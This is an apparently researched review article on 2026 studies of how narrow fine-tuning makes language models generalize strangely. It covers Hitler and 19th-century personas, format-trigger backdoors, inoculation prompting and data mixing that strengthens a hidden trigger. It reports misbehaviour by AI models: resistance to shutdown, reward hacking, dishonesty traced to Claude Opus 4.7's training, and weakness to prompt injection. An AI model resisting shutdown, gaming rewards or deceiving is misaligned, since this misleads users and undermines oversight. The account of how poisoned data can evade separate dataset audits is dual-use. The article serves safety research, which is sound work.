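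Other commenters disagreed about whether the results were surprising. One, called winter, argued that a language model continues text in whatever context its prompt suggests, and that fine-tuning strengthens some contexts and weakens others, so this kind of corruption is logical. Another, called lurker, imagined a doctor who knew the 19th-century names of birds and could still keep that knowledge separate from a patient's kidney disease. Lurker concluded that the model can't distinguish contexts and never will. The experiments contradict this, because the model with the format trigger behaved like Hitler in one context and normally in others, and the presidents models that succeeded could distinguish random-looking strings of digits. Models can separate contexts when their training data encourage it, but the bird dataset didn't, because it contained only one kind of question.

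The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, covered the paper in an issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*. The Center concluded that content filters on fine-tuning data are probably not enough to prevent sabotage, and that developers also need ways to audit a model's internals. It also asked how often ordinary training data that nobody has tampered with causes unpredictable generalization of this kind. The experiments had not addressed that question, because the researchers had chosen their datasets to produce striking effects.

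## 2026: replications, limits and attempts at prediction

Tests on other models gave mixed results. *Weird Generalization is Weirdly Brittle*, a paper from April 2026, found the effect only for specific models and datasets, and simple prompts during training removed it. Betley and colleagues had written that their replications on open models showed the effect was not a quirk of GPT-4.1. Both findings can be true, because an effect that appears in a few other models may still be absent from most. The bird names seem to work poorly on open models. Clarke and colleagues note that the December paper itself reported a much weaker effect on those models. When they trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, on 600 examples with obsolete bird names, the models gave 19th-century answers at most 10% of the time.

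Ye and colleagues obtained more robust results with their own datasets. They mostly used automated search to find sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would give a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, one of eight behaviours, including a 19th-century persona and resistance to being shut down. Of the resulting 6,575 datasets, 72% also raised the intended behaviour in all five other open models tested. For the 19th-century persona, the share was 85%. So small open models can pick up such a persona, even if Audubon's bird names are a poor way to produce it.

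However, the increases were often modest, and some datasets lost their effect when the researchers repeated the training. Surprising effects also transferred less reliably between models. Effects that all three AI auditors had guessed from reading the dataset carried over to all five models 84% of the time, compared with 53% for effects that all three had missed.

### Inoculation prompting and its limits

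Betley and colleagues expected inoculation prompting to help as a countermeasure. In this method, developers request the unwanted behaviour during training, often in the system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation), and remove the request afterwards. In Bayesian terms, the request makes the training data more likely under the model's normal persona, because an obliging assistant would also give a bad answer if asked for one.

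In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation on the version of the Hitler dataset with a format trigger, which also contains 3,000 ordinary examples. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", then asked each copy its name in the trigger format. Without inoculation, models had answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Four of the ten inoculated models never gave that answer, and three gave it at most 1% of the time. Inoculation failed in one model, which they excluded from further analysis.

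Putting the inoculation prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%, above the original 31%. Other system prompts also brought out the persona. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models reached 90% and others stayed at zero. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters had a substantial effect. The share of misaligned answers to general questions changed less, from 11% without inoculation to 6% with it, and 13% when the inoculation prompt was put back.

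The researchers use the term "conditional misalignment" for misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training context. They also found it in models trained on insecure code. Models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" later gave misaligned answers under the harmless system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". This system prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1.

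This work also changes the interpretation of an important control in the first emergent misalignment study, in which users in the training data asked for insecure code for a class and the misalignment almost disappeared. GPT-4.1 models trained on those examples look normal on the standard questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues put the questions inside a similar classroom request, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

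Diluting the bad data had a similar weakness. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations worked better, with a rate of 0.41% under the same system prompt.

Developers may not know in advance which behaviour to request, but the Hitler test suggests that a rough guess can help, since the inoculation prompt mentioned neither Hitler nor politics. A more specific prompt, which asked for an answer that a well-known 20th-century person might give, worked better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues warn against generalizing from two prompts. But if more specific prompts are safer, developers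 would still benefit from knowing what they are trying to prevent.

The problem was smaller when GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself. After training on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, 11.6% of its answers to the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. This is relevant to real products because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where a model usually learns from its own answers.

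### Personas from prompting alone

The Hitler persona doesn't require fine-tuning. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put the biographical questions and answers in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. With about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time when asked for details such as its name and birthplace. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell from 91 to 74.

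The rate of Hitler answers followed an S-shaped curve as the researchers added facts. Bayes' rule predicts this shape if each fact multiplies the odds of the persona by roughly the same factor. If the factor were ten, for instance, six facts would raise prior odds of one to a million to even odds.

Prompting also reproduced the Terminator result. After a single example, GPT-4.1 took on the villain's identity about 44% of the time when the prompt placed it in 1984. But up to 90 examples of bird names, German city names or Israeli dishes had essentially no effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that prompting works only when the examples point to a coherent persona that is common in the pretraining data. This can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on the same three datasets did change GPT-4.1's behavior.

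A reader who tried to reproduce the Hitler result suspected that the model was following an implicit instruction to play a role, because Llama had written in its answers that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. This made the reader more sceptical of the findings. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that persona induction by prompting is "largely role-play". They argued that a role is still a kind of persona, and mentioned early experiments in which fine-tuned personas seemed less of an act.

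That is a large concession, and it would explain which datasets worked. Unlike a list of birds, a list of personal facts reads like a riddle about who is speaking. The six-fact threshold may therefore measure how many facts Llama needs to solve the riddle, and is weak evidence about how fine-tuning changes a model.

Berczi and colleagues also used prompts to counteract fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filled its prompt with normal assistant answers, such as one saying that an AI doesn't wear glasses. This restored 68% of the lost alignment after two epochs of training, but only 14% after five. In a model with the format trigger, normal answers written in the trigger format cut the rate of Hitler answers from 60% to zero, while normal answers without the format raised it to 72%. The model seems to treat the two formats as separate situations, so evidence about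 one doesn't carry over to the other.

### Harmless data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found that mixing in modern answers can strengthen the effect of the obsolete bird names, although the forum reader who proposed mixing them expected it to weaken the effect. The researchers put the name Michael at the start of every request answered with an obsolete bird name, then added requests from James or Alice, answered with names from Audubon's book that are still in use.

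When fine-tuned on the obsolete names alone, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to 8.1% of general questions from Michael. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with current names, this rose to 71.9%, while answers to other users stayed mostly modern. The automated judge was lenient, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The added examples had to resemble the obsolete ones, as general instruction data had no such effect.

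The researchers call this "homeopathic learning" and offer a simple regression model to explain it. The model predicts old-fashioned answers from two features of the prompt, the task of naming a bird and the name Michael. The two always occur together in the obsolete examples, so those examples can't show which one matters. The regression penalizes large coefficients, and the task is a much bigger feature than a single name, so a small coefficient on the task fits the data with the smallest penalty. A general question from Michael doesn't involve that task and gets a modern answer. The added examples pair the same task with modern answers, so only the name Michael can explain the old-fashioned answers well. Since Michael can ask about anything, the persona now appears on every subject.

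In the model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ is the number of examples associated with the trait, n_c is the number of clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples match the others, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the penalty on the task and on the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 trait examples give L ≈ 0.03 on their own and L ≈ 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. In an experiment of that size, where a model that had been told to answer in German wrote the training examples as lists of numbers, German answers to Michael rose from 0% to 72%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the close match is not much of a test.

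According to this account, a model trained only on the obsolete names learns something like the birds-only persona, which is improbable under the Bayesian explanation. That fits the small models but not GPT-4.1, which became old-fashioned in general without any modern bird names in its fine-tuning data. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their regression can't explain why trait examples sometimes work alone when there are enough of them.

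Checking datasets separately can miss this backdoor. Suppose a company receives data from two suppliers and fine-tunes a test model on each batch. Both batches pass, because the obsolete names have very little effect alone and the current names are harmless, but a model trained on both has the backdoor.

Inoculation prompts can become triggers in the same way. Clarke and colleagues used an inoculation prompt throughout while training Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grading rule without properly doing the task. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the trained model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When they replaced four-fifths of the data with normal answers under a normal system prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. They suggest mixing data only after removing templates and tags that reveal each example's source,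 but they haven't tested this.

### Predicting what a dataset will do

In the study by Ye and colleagues, machine-learning researchers predicted side effects correctly in 63% of trials and the frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%. Both chose from a list of eight behaviours. Guessing would score 50%, because many datasets produced several of the eight and any of these counted as correct.

The 86% score overstates the model's ability. Of the datasets in the test, 67% increased resistance to shutdown, and the model often gave that answer. Giving it every time would have scored about 67%, which is higher than the researchers' score. When only the behaviour that each dataset was designed to produce counted as correct, the model still did clearly better than the researchers, scoring 57% to their 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. The test also provided a list of behaviours to choose from, which a real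 developer would not have.

Other groups have tried to predict how far a behaviour will spread. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded a model's internal activity on 822 questions before any harmful fine-tuning and measured how far each question was from the average of the training prompts. The closer a question was to that average, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering) across 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the best-performing layer of each network. Many other layers showed the same pattern.

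Li and colleagues consider this evidence against the persona explanation, because models that were only prompted to act evil showed no such relationship with distance. They also dispute the finding by Soligo and colleagues that different bad datasets produce nearly the same internal direction. When they took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, misalignment increased. These results count against a single evil persona that is equally strong everywhere, but they are easier to reconcile with the view of Dubiński and colleagues that models learn conditional personas, which appear only in some contexts.

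Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, used behaviour instead of internal activity. They fine-tuned five open models on unsafe or sycophantic (excessively flattering) advice in one field and measured how often the same trait appeared in others. The rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new field) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For each pair of fields, the different models fell close to one line. When the researchers predicted a model that they had left out of the calculation, the median R² (1 is a perfect prediction) was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

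Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing its slope β. In the most closely examined model, LoRA and full fine-tuning gave slopes within 0.13 of each other. This is evidence against Cundy's hypothesis that LoRA causes broad personality changes by restricting how much a model can change. The choice of layers mattered more. The slope from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trainable and 0.37 when only the last three were. Training only the last layers could therefore teach the narrow behaviour with less spread.

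The system prompt used in training also affects how widely a learned behaviour spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours under 15 system prompts. The further a system prompt moved the model's internal activity from that of its default assistant, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. This may partly explain why inoculation with an odd request for role-play keeps a persona out of ordinary conversations.

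Zhao and colleagues also added a penalty for changing the default persona, much like the one Soligo and colleagues had used to produce narrow misalignment. In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

All three methods require a developer to choose a behaviour before estimating or limiting how far it will spread. None would have revealed that fine-tuning a model on obsolete bird names leads it to say the US has 38 states. Betley and colleagues had suggested that a general predictive theory might be hard to find.

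### Claude Opus 4.7

A possible case from a commercial product became public in May 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 disclosed that the previous model, Opus 4.7, had been trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. The company found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8.

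Ye and colleagues cite this as a business-skills dataset with a surprising side effect. Anthropic refers more broadly to training environments, and doesn't describe their content or how it traced the dishonesty to them. Its example is Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Opus 4.7 had misbehaved in the simulation, but Opus 4.8 did not. Dishonesty in a simulated business is fairly close to training in business skills, so this generalization is less striking than the one from bird names to the number of US states. It does show that harmful side effects can arise unintentionally.

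Removing the training made Opus 4.8 easier to scam and worse at negotiating. At the maximum effort setting, it finished the simulated year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that the removal also made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Anthropic reported the greater vulnerability but did not attribute it to this change. The company was working on new training to improve the model's business skills while keeping it honest.
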